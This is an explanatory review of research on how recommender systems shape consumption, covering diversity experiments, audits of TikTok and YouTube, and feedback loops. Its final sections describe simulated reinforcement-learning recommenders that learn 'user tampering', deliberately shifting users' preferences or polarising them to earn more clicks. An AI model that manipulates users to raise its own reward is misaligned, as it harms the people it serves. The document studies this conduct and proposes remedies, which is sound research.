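In the 2000s, many people expected recommenders to end the dominance of hits by leading customers to obscure products they would never have found alone. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argued that some common systems could strengthen that dominance instead. These systems recommended what similar customers had bought, so they could not recommend a product that hardly anyone had bought, however good it was. Products that already sold well got more recommendations, which increased their sales further.

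Their simplest model has two products and customers who arrive one after another. The system always recommends the product that has sold more so far. Each customer accepts the recommendation with probability r, and otherwise chooses the first product with probability p. The chance that a customer buys the first product is then:

p(1 − r) + r, if the system recommends it

p(1 − r), if the system recommends the other one

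Suppose customers would choose film A 60% of the time and film B 40% of the time on their own, but they accept 30% of recommendations, which are always for the better-selling film. If A takes the lead, its share of new sales rises to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3, or 72%. But if B gets ahead through a few early sales, A's share falls to 42%. B then outsells A and will probably keep its lead, although most people would have preferred A. Later researchers have studied more elaborate versions of this feedback loop by simulating systems that retrain repeatedly on the choices they influenced.

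Customers may not notice that overall consumption is narrowing, because each of them can be discovering new things. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four users and four items. At first, each user consumes one item, and each consumes a different one. A recommender then leads all four users to consume the same two of those items. Individual diversity has doubled, from one item per user to two, while aggregate diversity has halved, from four items to two.

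Fleder and Hosanagar also found that sales can become more diverse when a shop's recommendations replace its best-seller list, because the list favours popular products even more strongly than the recommendations do. When they simulated real algorithms, they found that giving popular items less weight, as some designs do, may not be enough to increase diversity.

The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, showed how much other people's choices can affect what someone consumes, even without personalisation. Visitors to a website listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Only some could also see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split these visitors into separate groups, each with its own count that started at zero. The hits were bigger when people could see the counts,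 and different groups ended up with different hits. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A download count is closer to a best-seller list than to a modern recommender because everyone in a group sees the same numbers.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomised field experiment on recommendations across product categories. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary of the results, introducing a recommender lowered aggregate diversity but left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. Fleder and Hosanagar had described the same pattern ten years earlier.

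### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues, a team from MIT and Spotify, found the reverse in a two-week experiment in spring 2019. It included 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen, with ten suggestions. For the treatment group, a neural network picked the podcasts, based mainly on the music each person listened to. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

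Personalisation raised the number of podcasts people played by 28.90%. All the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

The researchers then looked at how listening was spread across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy, true crime and news. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.51% lower in the treatment group, meaning that listeners were more specialised. Aggregate diversity was 5.96% higher because listeners were also less like one another.

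Holtz and colleagues point out that the figure for individual diversity doesn't cleanly measure the effect of personalisation. It leaves out everyone who played nothing, and personalisation changed who those people were. The shelf drew in newcomers, and someone who tries a single comedy podcast has zero diversity by this measure, so the average could fall even if personalisation didn't narrow anyone's tastes.

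Holtz and colleagues point to differences in the algorithms, the settings and the ways of measuring diversity to explain why the two field experiments disagreed. The experiments also made different comparisons, because Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of a recommender, while Spotify compared personal suggestions with a popularity list. A popularity list pushes everyone in a group towards the same ten podcasts, so almost any personal selection will spread listening more widely. Both experiments tested systems that are now old, and newer algorithms can do more with the same data.

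### Two months of updates at Netflix

The largest recent experiment, a 2025 Netflix holdback on 8.5 million subscribers that Aridor and colleagues analysed, tested whether improvements to an already advanced recommender concentrate viewing or spread it out. One group received routine updates to the recommender and the other did not. Engineers changed the structure of the ranking models, adjusted the weights given to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, built special rankers for parts of the app, and refreshed the training data. None of the updates aimed to promote either popular or less popular titles.

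Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by how often people played them, and called the top 5% superstars, the bottom half the long tail, and the rest the middle tail. The updated system recommended fewer superstars and more middle-tail titles, and viewing shifted in the same direction. The long tail hardly changed. Concentration, again measured by HHI, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

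People also watched a little more. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. The share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5%. Subscribers could have searched for the superstars or closed the app if the new suggestions had been poor, so the extra viewing suggests that the middle-tail titles appealed to them.

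The researchers attribute this to how much data each title generates. When a recommender has too little data on what somebody likes, it tends to suggest a popular title. Better algorithms need less data to identify when that person would prefer something less well known. They can do little more for superstars, which already reach the people who want them, or for the long tail, where there is still too little data and few people would rank any one title first. Most of the room for improvement is therefore among moderately popular titles.

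Whether subscribers got better matches is less clear. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But as a share of the titles they started, positive ratings fell slightly, as did titles watched for at least 30 minutes. The shares watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes did not change, nor did the ratio of positive to negative ratings.

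One possible reason is that the better recommendations persuaded people to start more titles that only mildly interested them. People's later choices tend to suit them less well than their earlier ones, so extra viewing would lower the average even if nobody got a worse recommendation. Aridor and colleagues tried to correct for this but could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse. The experiment is good evidence that the updates led people to watch more, but weaker evidence that people liked what they watched better.

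These changes are small because the experiment measured only two months of updates. The number of days on which people played something rose by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the 4% that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to the move from matrix factorisation to the current system. The effects on concentration were nevertheless in the same direction in both studies. Older recommendation methods do favour hits, as Fleder and Hosanagar warned, and better personalisation at Netflix has weakened that tendency without drawing many viewers to the most obscure titles.

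Netflix employed or paid everyone who wrote the two studies, and most of the researchers behind the choice model also hold a financial stake in the company. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the mixed findings on match quality don't entirely favor Netflix. But the data belong to Netflix, and Zielnicki and colleagues withheld their estimates of how much viewing particular titles generate as confidential and decline to say whether recommendations make subscribers better off.

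Aridor and colleagues expect their findings to apply to music, books and social media, where consuming another item costs nothing extra, as long as the system already matches popular items to users well and has enough data on moderately popular ones. They are more cautious about newer systems and smaller platforms, which may not meet these conditions.

How the company makes money probably matters too. Netflix charges a subscription, so it wants people to find enough to watch that they stay, and it treats plays and thumbs-up ratings as signs that they will. A shop, or a shopping assistant built on a language model, can earn more from some products than from others, and a customer who follows a bad recommendation loses money as well as time. Adomavicius and colleagues worried in 2011 that shops might inflate predicted ratings to increase sales. A feed funded by advertising has a different incentive,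 because it earns money from the time people spend on it and the advertisements they see, whether or not they would pay to come back.

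## How users and the system reshape each other over time

A recommender system trains on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce. The Spotify experiment lasted two weeks and the Netflix holdback 60 days, which is long enough to measure the effects of a set of recommendations but gives this feedback little time to build up. A slight bias in a feed may matter only after many rounds of recommendation and retraining.

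### Once round the loop

Suppose a video app shows a new user nine football videos and one gardening video, because football is popular. She watches five of the football videos and skips the gardening one, a dull clip about lawn feed. The app records those ten responses but has no data on how she would respond to the hundreds of gardening videos it didn't show, some of which she would have loved. When the system next retrains, it lowers its estimate of her interest in gardening, and her next feed is all football.

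If the system overestimates a user's interest in football, she will skip football videos and the estimate will fall. But if it underestimates her interest in gardening, it won't show her gardening videos, so it won't get the data it needs to correct the mistake. The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items partly at random, as Netflix does. The drawback is that most random items suit the user less well than the system's best guess.

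Suppose a user's feed is full of football after a month on an app. She may have become a fan during that month. She may also have been a fan all along, or still prefer gardening and watch football because it is there. In either of those cases, only the system's estimate of her has changed. The app's logs can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to offer her football and gardening on equal terms before and after the month.

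### How a preference could run away

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), from Harvard and Facebook, worked out what happens if users do change. They modelled a matrix factorisation system that gives every item a score for a user and converts it into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, a positive score means a higher chance and a negative score means a lower one. The system is more likely to show items with higher scores.

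The model's central assumption is that users drift in the direction of the system's estimate and overshoot it:

true chance of liking − predicted chance = γ × room left × r(score)

r(score) = 2.33 × score × e^(−score²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence. The "room left" is the distance from the prediction to 100% for items with positive scores, and to 0% for items with negative ones. If a user has a γ of 0.5 and an item has a score of 1, the system predicts a 73% chance that she likes it, but the true chance is 85%. For an item with a score of −1, the system predicts 27% and the true chance is 15%. The drift is largest for items the user has a mild opinion about, and almost vanishes for those she already loves or hates.

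When a user responds more warmly than predicted, the system raises its estimate of her preference. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that her response will then exceed the new estimate too, and prove that this process can settle only if the system has recorded no preference for her. Any recorded preference grows with every update. The proof requires that users drift in this way and that the catalogue varies along every dimension the system uses to describe items. If those dimensions are also uncorrelated, every item's score moves further from zero, so both likes and dislikes grow stronger.

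In simulations, the feed narrowed faster when the system favoured high-scoring items more strongly and when users were more sensitive. Even when "problematic" items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, users inclined to like them saw more and more of them, and borderline items led users towards them. The feed narrowed less when the system updated its estimates more slowly.

The runaway result depends heavily on the overshoot. A user who tires of a subject will respond less warmly than predicted, and the system will lower its estimate. The proof also doesn't establish how quickly a preference runs away, so in principle it could take a lifetime.

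Facebook tested a remedy on people whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity for a week. For three weeks, it cut the scores of such videos by 90% for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The system had apparently been showing them more of it than was best even for engagement. Nobody measured what these users wanted before or after, so the test can't show that their preferences had drifted.

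### A feed with two topics

A simpler example, with an invented rule, shows what a runaway needs. A user divides her interest between cycling and cookery. Her interest in cycling is x, and the rest, 1 − x, is her interest in cookery. The system knows x exactly but exaggerates it:

share of cycling in the feed: s = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Her interest then moves a tenth of the way towards what she has seen:

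next interest = x + 0.1(s − x)

If her interest in cycling (x) starts at 0.60, cycling gets 69% of the feed and her interest rises to about 0.609. The next feed is 71% cycling, and her interest rises to about 0.619. Each step is small, but her interest reaches 0.72 after ten rounds and 0.86 after twenty.

| Assumption | Interest after 10 rounds | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| The feed exaggerates and the user follows it | 0.72 | Close to 1 |
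| The feed matches her interest exactly (s = x) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The feed exaggerates but her interest never changes | 0.60 | 0.60, with a feed that is 69% cycling |
| The feed exaggerates, and her old interest pulls her back equally strongly | 0.68 | 0.75, with a feed that is 90% cycling |

Interest would also stay at exactly 0.50, but that balance is unstable. At 0.51 it starts to climb, and at 0.49 cookery begins to take over. Interest therefore runs away only if the feed exaggerates it and the user follows the feed without much pull in the other direction. The last row is perhaps the most lifelike. The feed becomes nearly all cycling, the user's interest in cycling grows moderately, and then both stop changing.

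### A campaign that kept people awake

A large experiment in China gives a rare view of the feedback loop between users and the system on a real platform. In spring 2022, a short-video app with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record friendly clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app slightly raised these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The boost ended once a clip had appeared in the user's feed, and the campaign lasted about a week.

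In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. In the campaign week, treated users spent 2.18% more time on the app overall and 14.75% more late at night. Overall use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

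Those figures are averages for the whole treatment group, but only 18.5% of that group ever received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the controls. If the clips caused the whole difference, people who received one because of the campaign roughly doubled their late-night use. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, which suggests that the randomisation worked.

Luo and colleagues explain the result as accidental exploration. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and collected too little data to correct the estimate. When the campaign pushed such a video into their feeds, they responded, and the system revised its estimate. According to this explanation, the users' tastes stayed the same and the feed got better at matching them.

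Changes in the feed support this. Treated users' feeds shifted towards games, anime and sport and away from news, and the shift lasted after the bonus ended. The subjects that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the campaign. Users also became more likely to play whatever the app recommended, but this increase was spread across nearly all subjects. If the clips had worked only as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been largest for celebrity-related videos. The clips probably didn't make people fonder of the app in general, because users spent no more or less time on live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control.

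The explanation still has gaps. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% in the campaign week, less than half the rise for games, and by 0.6% in the following weeks. The effect on usage was largest in the campaign week, when the system had had little time to learn from one half-minute clip. Luo and colleagues also expected the feed to change most for people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The results follow that pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers could observe the feeds but not the system's estimates of its users, so they had to infer the learning step.

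### Popularity and the most active users

The feedback loop can also connect users, so that one person's reactions affect what others see. A ranking system that learns from everyone's reactions is influenced most by the people who react most, and on political topics, they tend to be people with strong views.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two controlled experiments with Americans. Participants saw ten news articles about the same event, each labeled with its outlet's political leaning, and chose one to read. They then said whether they would "like" or share it on social media. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

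In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked than the one just below it. People on the far left and far right chose articles from their own part of the spectrum about 1.5 times as often as expected by chance. They would also have liked or shared roughly half of what they read, compared with 30 to 40% among moderates and centrists.

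In the second experiment, 1,534 people each saw a list of articles whose order depended on earlier participants' behaviour. In the neutral version, everybody shared one ranking and each click earned an article one point. In the other version, the left, centre and right groups each had their own ranking, and a click followed by a like or share earned an article 101 points.

Under the personalised ranking that rewarded engagement, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on the most partisan articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. The most right-wing articles ranked, on average, at position 7.7 in the neutral list and 3.2 in the list for right-leaning users. Based on the researchers' estimate of the effect of position, a rise of that size makes an article nearly 50% more likely to get a click, other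 things being equal.

This could happen without any participant changing their mind. Committed partisans pushed the articles they liked up the list, and milder partisans then found those articles near the top. Each person saw only one list per topic, so nobody went through the feedback loop more than once.

The researchers designed the setting to make the mechanism visible. They rewarded likes heavily, counting each as a hundred clicks, and their "extreme" category included outlets that the comparison site Ground News classes simply as left or right. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so only the researchers' simulations separate the two. In these, personalisation had the larger effect on the gap between what left- and right-leaning users read. Each combination of topic and ranking ran only three times, and the increase in extreme reading was not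 significant for climate change. The study tracked what people clicked on but did not measure changes in their attitudes.

### Two years of retraining, simulated

Outside researchers can't retrain a platform's recommender every month and watch the effects for two years, so they simulate the process. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from real Amazon purchase histories and let simulated customers choose partly from recommendations and partly on their own. The feedback loop seemed to make each customer's purchases more varied while concentrating total sales on fewer products. Fleder and Hosanagar had warned of the same combination.

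Four months later, the group revised that interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They added listening histories from the music site Last.fm and tested eight recommenders, retrained monthly for two simulated years. They varied the share of choices that came from recommendations, from none to all. Customers who relied more on recommendations generally did have more varied consumption at the end of the two years. But for any fixed level of reliance, individuals' consumption became less varied from month to month, with every recommender and in both datasets. The group had missed this decline earlier because they had compared different customers at the end of the simulation.

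The decline in variety is weaker evidence against recommenders than it sounds, because it followed a similar course at every level of reliance on recommendations, including in simulations where nobody used them. The rule for independent choices may be responsible, since it draws 40% of a customer's options from their past purchases and another 40% from current bestsellers. "Variety" here also means how evenly customers spread their purchases across the products they buy, so someone who buys only coffee and socks, in equal numbers, gets a perfect score.

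The effect on total sales varied much more. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when one product gets all the sales. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, it was 0.71 without recommendations and 0.95 when customers followed only recommendations. The differences were mild on Last.fm, and in both datasets concentration grew more slowly over time and seemed to approach a limit. At Netflix, two months of real updates moved viewing slightly away from the biggest hits, so these simulations are not reliable forecasts for any particular platform.

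### Do recommendations lead people to extremes?

Critics have long claimed that YouTube's recommendations draw ordinary viewers towards extremist videos. Many people who watch such videos use recommendations, but they might have found the same videos anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment to separate the two explanations.

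Researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users. Far-right videos featured heavily in 93 of them, although such histories made up only about 1% of the panel's total. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed the recommendations instead. One took the top suggestion beside the video, another took a random suggestion from the same list, and the third took a random one from the home page.

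On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots kept following them, and a test with far-left viewers gave similar results. The gap between real people and the recommendation-following bots grew when the people had just watched several far-right videos in a row. These bursts apparently reflect a change in what the person wants, since YouTube did not respond by recommending more of the same.

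The researchers also had bots watch videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switch to a centrist's. After about 30 videos from the centrist's history, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from beside the video, regardless of how long the far-right history was. A few still appeared on the home page after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly when the far-right history was longer.

This is strong evidence that YouTube doesn't pull the typical viewer towards extremes, at least since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out extreme videos, because the bots took the top suggestion or picked at random, while these viewers can choose the most extreme of the thirty on offer. The real viewers in the comparison had also been using YouTube already, so its recommendations may have shaped their tastes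 before the study began. And because viewing data doesn't show what people think, researchers have needed separate experiments with people to find out whether YouTube's recommendations change attitudes.

### Mental health on TikTok

TikTok's main feed adapts quickly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used bots that rewatched and liked every video on their assigned subject and followed its creator. The feed began to respond after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Gaming videos eventually made up 67% of what the gaming bots were shown, and food videos made up 52% of what the food bots were shown.

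This speed is mostly a convenience when the subject is food, but it is more worrying when the subject is depression. In 2023 Amnesty International ran more than 30 automated TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to the accounts were about mental health, according to EDRi's *TikTok's 'For You' feed risks pushing children and young people*.

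*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) found a similar share in January 2026. Two of the audit's researchers also worked on the YouTube study. The researchers gave 30 new accounts one day of searches that either expressed distress ("I feel depressed and lonely") or asked for help ("depression help"). The accounts then scrolled through about 40 videos a day for a week.

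| What the account did with mental-health videos | Their share of its feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them for longer than other videos | About 45% |
| Watched all videos briefly | About 16–20% |
| Skipped them sooner than other videos | About 11–13% |

The type of search made little difference to these shares. Among the accounts that kept watching, those that had asked for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones. But every group saw some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm. Accounts that skipped mental-health videos saw fewer of them, but about the same proportion were harmful.

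Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single day of searching has a lasting effect. But they did not include any accounts that had never searched, so some of the remaining 11 to 20% may be what TikTok shows any new user. The software that labelled the videos was also only moderately accurate, and less so at recognising harmful ones.

The TikTok and YouTube results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The YouTube study found that recommendations were milder than what real people went on to watch. The TikTok audit compared bots with one another and found that TikTok showed more mental-health videos to those that watched more of them. Lingering on every such video is in effect a request for more, and these videos made up 45% of the feed of a bot that did so. The audit didn't measure how many a distressed person would have sought out without TikTok's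 help, but it does show that the feed responds to watching largely regardless of the reason for it.

Real users' viewing histories suggest that a topic may be harder to remove from a TikTok feed than to add. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 Americans. The Post compared the 50 videos shown before each mental-health video with the 50 shown after it, separating cases where the user watched the video from cases where the user skipped it. On average, it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one mental-health video to the end, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its system works. The users were volunteers using the app as they normally would, so their other activity on it may explain part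 of the difference.

Amy Russell learned about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from TikTok, sought an assessment and received a diagnosis that she says changed her life for the better. Afterwards she could not get ADHD videos out of her feed, and they seemed to become stranger and less trustworthy. The recommendations had matched her interest at first but were slow to change after it passed.

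TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, which users can find in the share menu or by long-pressing a video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it on cooking, fitness and sports betting videos in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They copied accounts' viewing histories, then had the copies behave differently. Skipping videos and using the button both reduced the unwanted subject, and the button usually worked better. But when accounts started watching the subject again, it often dominated their feeds again, especially for cooking and fitness.

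*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) documents that audits of the platform go out of date quickly and are hard to repeat. Audits that use bots also can reveal only how the system's estimate of a user's tastes changes, because bots have no tastes of their own. A cook who returns to cooking videos probably wants to see more of them, but a gambler who watches one betting clip after avoiding them for a month may hope not to be shown more.

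## When a system scores better by changing its users

A feed can drift towards one subject even if the system's objective doesn't reward the drift. The risk is greater when a system learns to maximise engagement over weeks or months, because changing a user can then raise its score.

### Recommendation as a sequence of moves

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose a sequence of actions. After each action, the software receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns which actions in which situations lead to the highest total reward, including actions that put it at a disadvantage at first. A chess program trained this way can learn to sacrifice a piece for a later advantage. Researchers call the learned rule for choosing actions a policy.

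Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out recommendation in these terms. An action is a recommendation, and the reward is a click or a like. The "state" is the system's record of what it has shown the user and how the user responded. The policy maximises:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first recommendation, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is 0, only the next reaction counts, which is close to how X's weighted sum treats a post. When γ is 0.999, a click thirty recommendations from now counts 97% as much as a click now.

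The record leaves out the user's preferences. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The full state therefore has to include the user's preferences, which the system can't observe but its recommendations can alter.

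A system can get more clicks by changing its users. Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Right-wing articles annoy her, and each one she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.1, up to a maximum of 75%. The system shows her some right-wing articles first, then only left-wing ones, which she now clicks on more often. The 1.1 multiplier is invented, and the other figures come from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

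| Right-wing articles shown first | Expected clicks in 8 recommendations | Expected clicks in 30 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 18.0 |

Showing the user what she already likes works best over eight recommendations, but over thirty, the system gets 50% more clicks if the first seven annoy her.

### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this strategy user tampering. They analyse it with a causal diagram, in which arrows connect each recommendation to whatever it can affect. One path runs from the recommendation to the user's recorded response and then to the reward, which is how designers intend the system to work. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's preferences, then to her responses to later recommendations, and then to the reward. If the system can increase its reward through the second path, it can learn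 to tamper.

By their definition, a system actually exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change users' preferences. This covers any change in a user that raises the system's score, including one the user would welcome.

One possible remedy is to score the system on how well its recommendations match a fixed model of the user, so that changing the real user would not raise its score. But if the user then became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep recommending what she liked before.

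Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system recommended 30 articles to every user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own. This rule was loosely based on research into polarisation on social media. The system used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run total of points for each action in each state. With enough training, the basic version is guaranteed to reach the best policy. Large platforms generally need a version with neural networks, which has no such guarantee.

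With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It followed the same sequence with right-wing users, but with left and right swapped. Centrists' preferences did not respond to its choices, and it showed them articles they liked. It used the same strategy on types of partisan user that were not included in its training.

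The result shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit an effect on users without being instructed to. It doesn't measure how easily real people change, because the researchers wrote that effect into the simulation.

The tampering policy earned little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a safer one did about as well. But the crude policy also influenced users. About a third of its random picks came from the opposing side, which polarised partisans by accident, so the comparison doesn't show how well a policy with no influence would have done.

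### Incentives that designers did not mean to reveal

A system may also benefit from influencing its users when its designers meant it only to make good predictions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can improve if it gets better at predicting, or if its users become easier to predict because their interests change or the less predictable ones leave.

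Ordinary training usually hides the option of changing users, because the system never learns how its predictions affect later users. Krueger and colleagues found that adding another layer of training could reveal this option. They used population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best.

They tested this with a simple game in which cooperating lowers a player's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. With population-based training, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations, because copies that happened to cooperate scored better and survived.

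A version of Q-learning that gave future rewards no weight (γ = 0) failed the test even without the extra layer. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its previous action, so the rounds in which it cooperated were often already better because it had cooperated before. It credited that benefit to its current action. Setting γ to zero therefore does not always keep a system from acting in ways that benefit later rounds.

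Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who got articles they liked visited more often. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved further and faster, and the mix of users changed more quickly. Compared with ordinary systems of the same accuracy, systems trained this way caused more change when they were more than 60% accurate and less change when they were less accurate.

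The researchers also tried a remedy, moving the learners between separate copies of the environment so that one learner's efforts to change users would benefit another. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

A company makes a somewhat similar selection when it tests many versions of its ranking and keeps the one that retains users best after a month, even if each version predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study that practice, but their results suggest that how a company chooses between systems can matter as much as what each system is trained to predict.

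### Estimating a shift and penalising it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, and it learns to estimate each user's preferences and predict how they will change. The researchers can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change with a new recommender.

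They compare the resulting preferences with two references. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is "natural" drift, which they define as the way her preferences would change if the recommendations were random. A random feed is a rough substitute for having no recommender, and field studies face a similar problem in choosing a baseline. The new training objective is:

score = engagement judged by current preferences + a × engagement judged by initial preferences + b × engagement judged by natural preferences

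The weights a and b set how much the references count. Suppose a system turns a fan of cookery videos into a follower of arguments about traffic. When she watches another argument, the system gains on the first term but loses on the other two, because neither her old self nor the person she would otherwise have become would have enjoyed it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The table gives average totals per session. The penalised system weights its three terms equally.

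| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one narrow region. The items users chose from its recommendations had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, which seems larger than the slight reduction the researchers describe. When they trained the systems on their learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%.

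The researchers designed the setting so that a long-horizon system would score better by shifting users' preferences, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this. The method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, though its estimates stayed fairly accurate when that assumption was somewhat wrong. The simulation left out people's beliefs about the world, which also affect their tastes.

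### Planning less far ahead

A simpler remedy is to have the system plan fewer steps ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, converting him gives the same total after two steps and a higher one from the third. A system that plans only one step ahead would therefore score better by leaving him alone.

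They also prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a user can change only once. If the changed user would bring in a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, a system with a long enough horizon does best by changing her.

Some harmful influence, however, raises a system's score immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a one-step system will choose it, while a system with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender, say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short-horizon system can also influence users without any incentive to do so. In the 2022 simulation, the short-horizon recommender pushed users towards the same range of tastes as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

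Scoring a system over a shorter period removes the reward for slow persuasion that lowers the score at first, but it also leaves out the long-term damage from quick tricks. Which effect matters more probably depends on the platform and how easily its users change.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a hard limit instead of a penalty. At each step t, they compare the preferences a user would be likely to have under the recommender with those she would be likely to have under a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, the recommender is acceptable only if:

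Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for cumulative influence, and δ is a cap that applies at each step. Suppose a user's interest in cycling would stay at 0.60 under the baseline, but an exaggerating feed raises it to 0.609, 0.619, 0.630 and then 0.641. The four distances from the baseline add up to 0.099, just under a budget of 0.1. If her interest then stayed at 0.641, the next step would add another 0.041 and exceed the budget, even though her interest had not changed any further.

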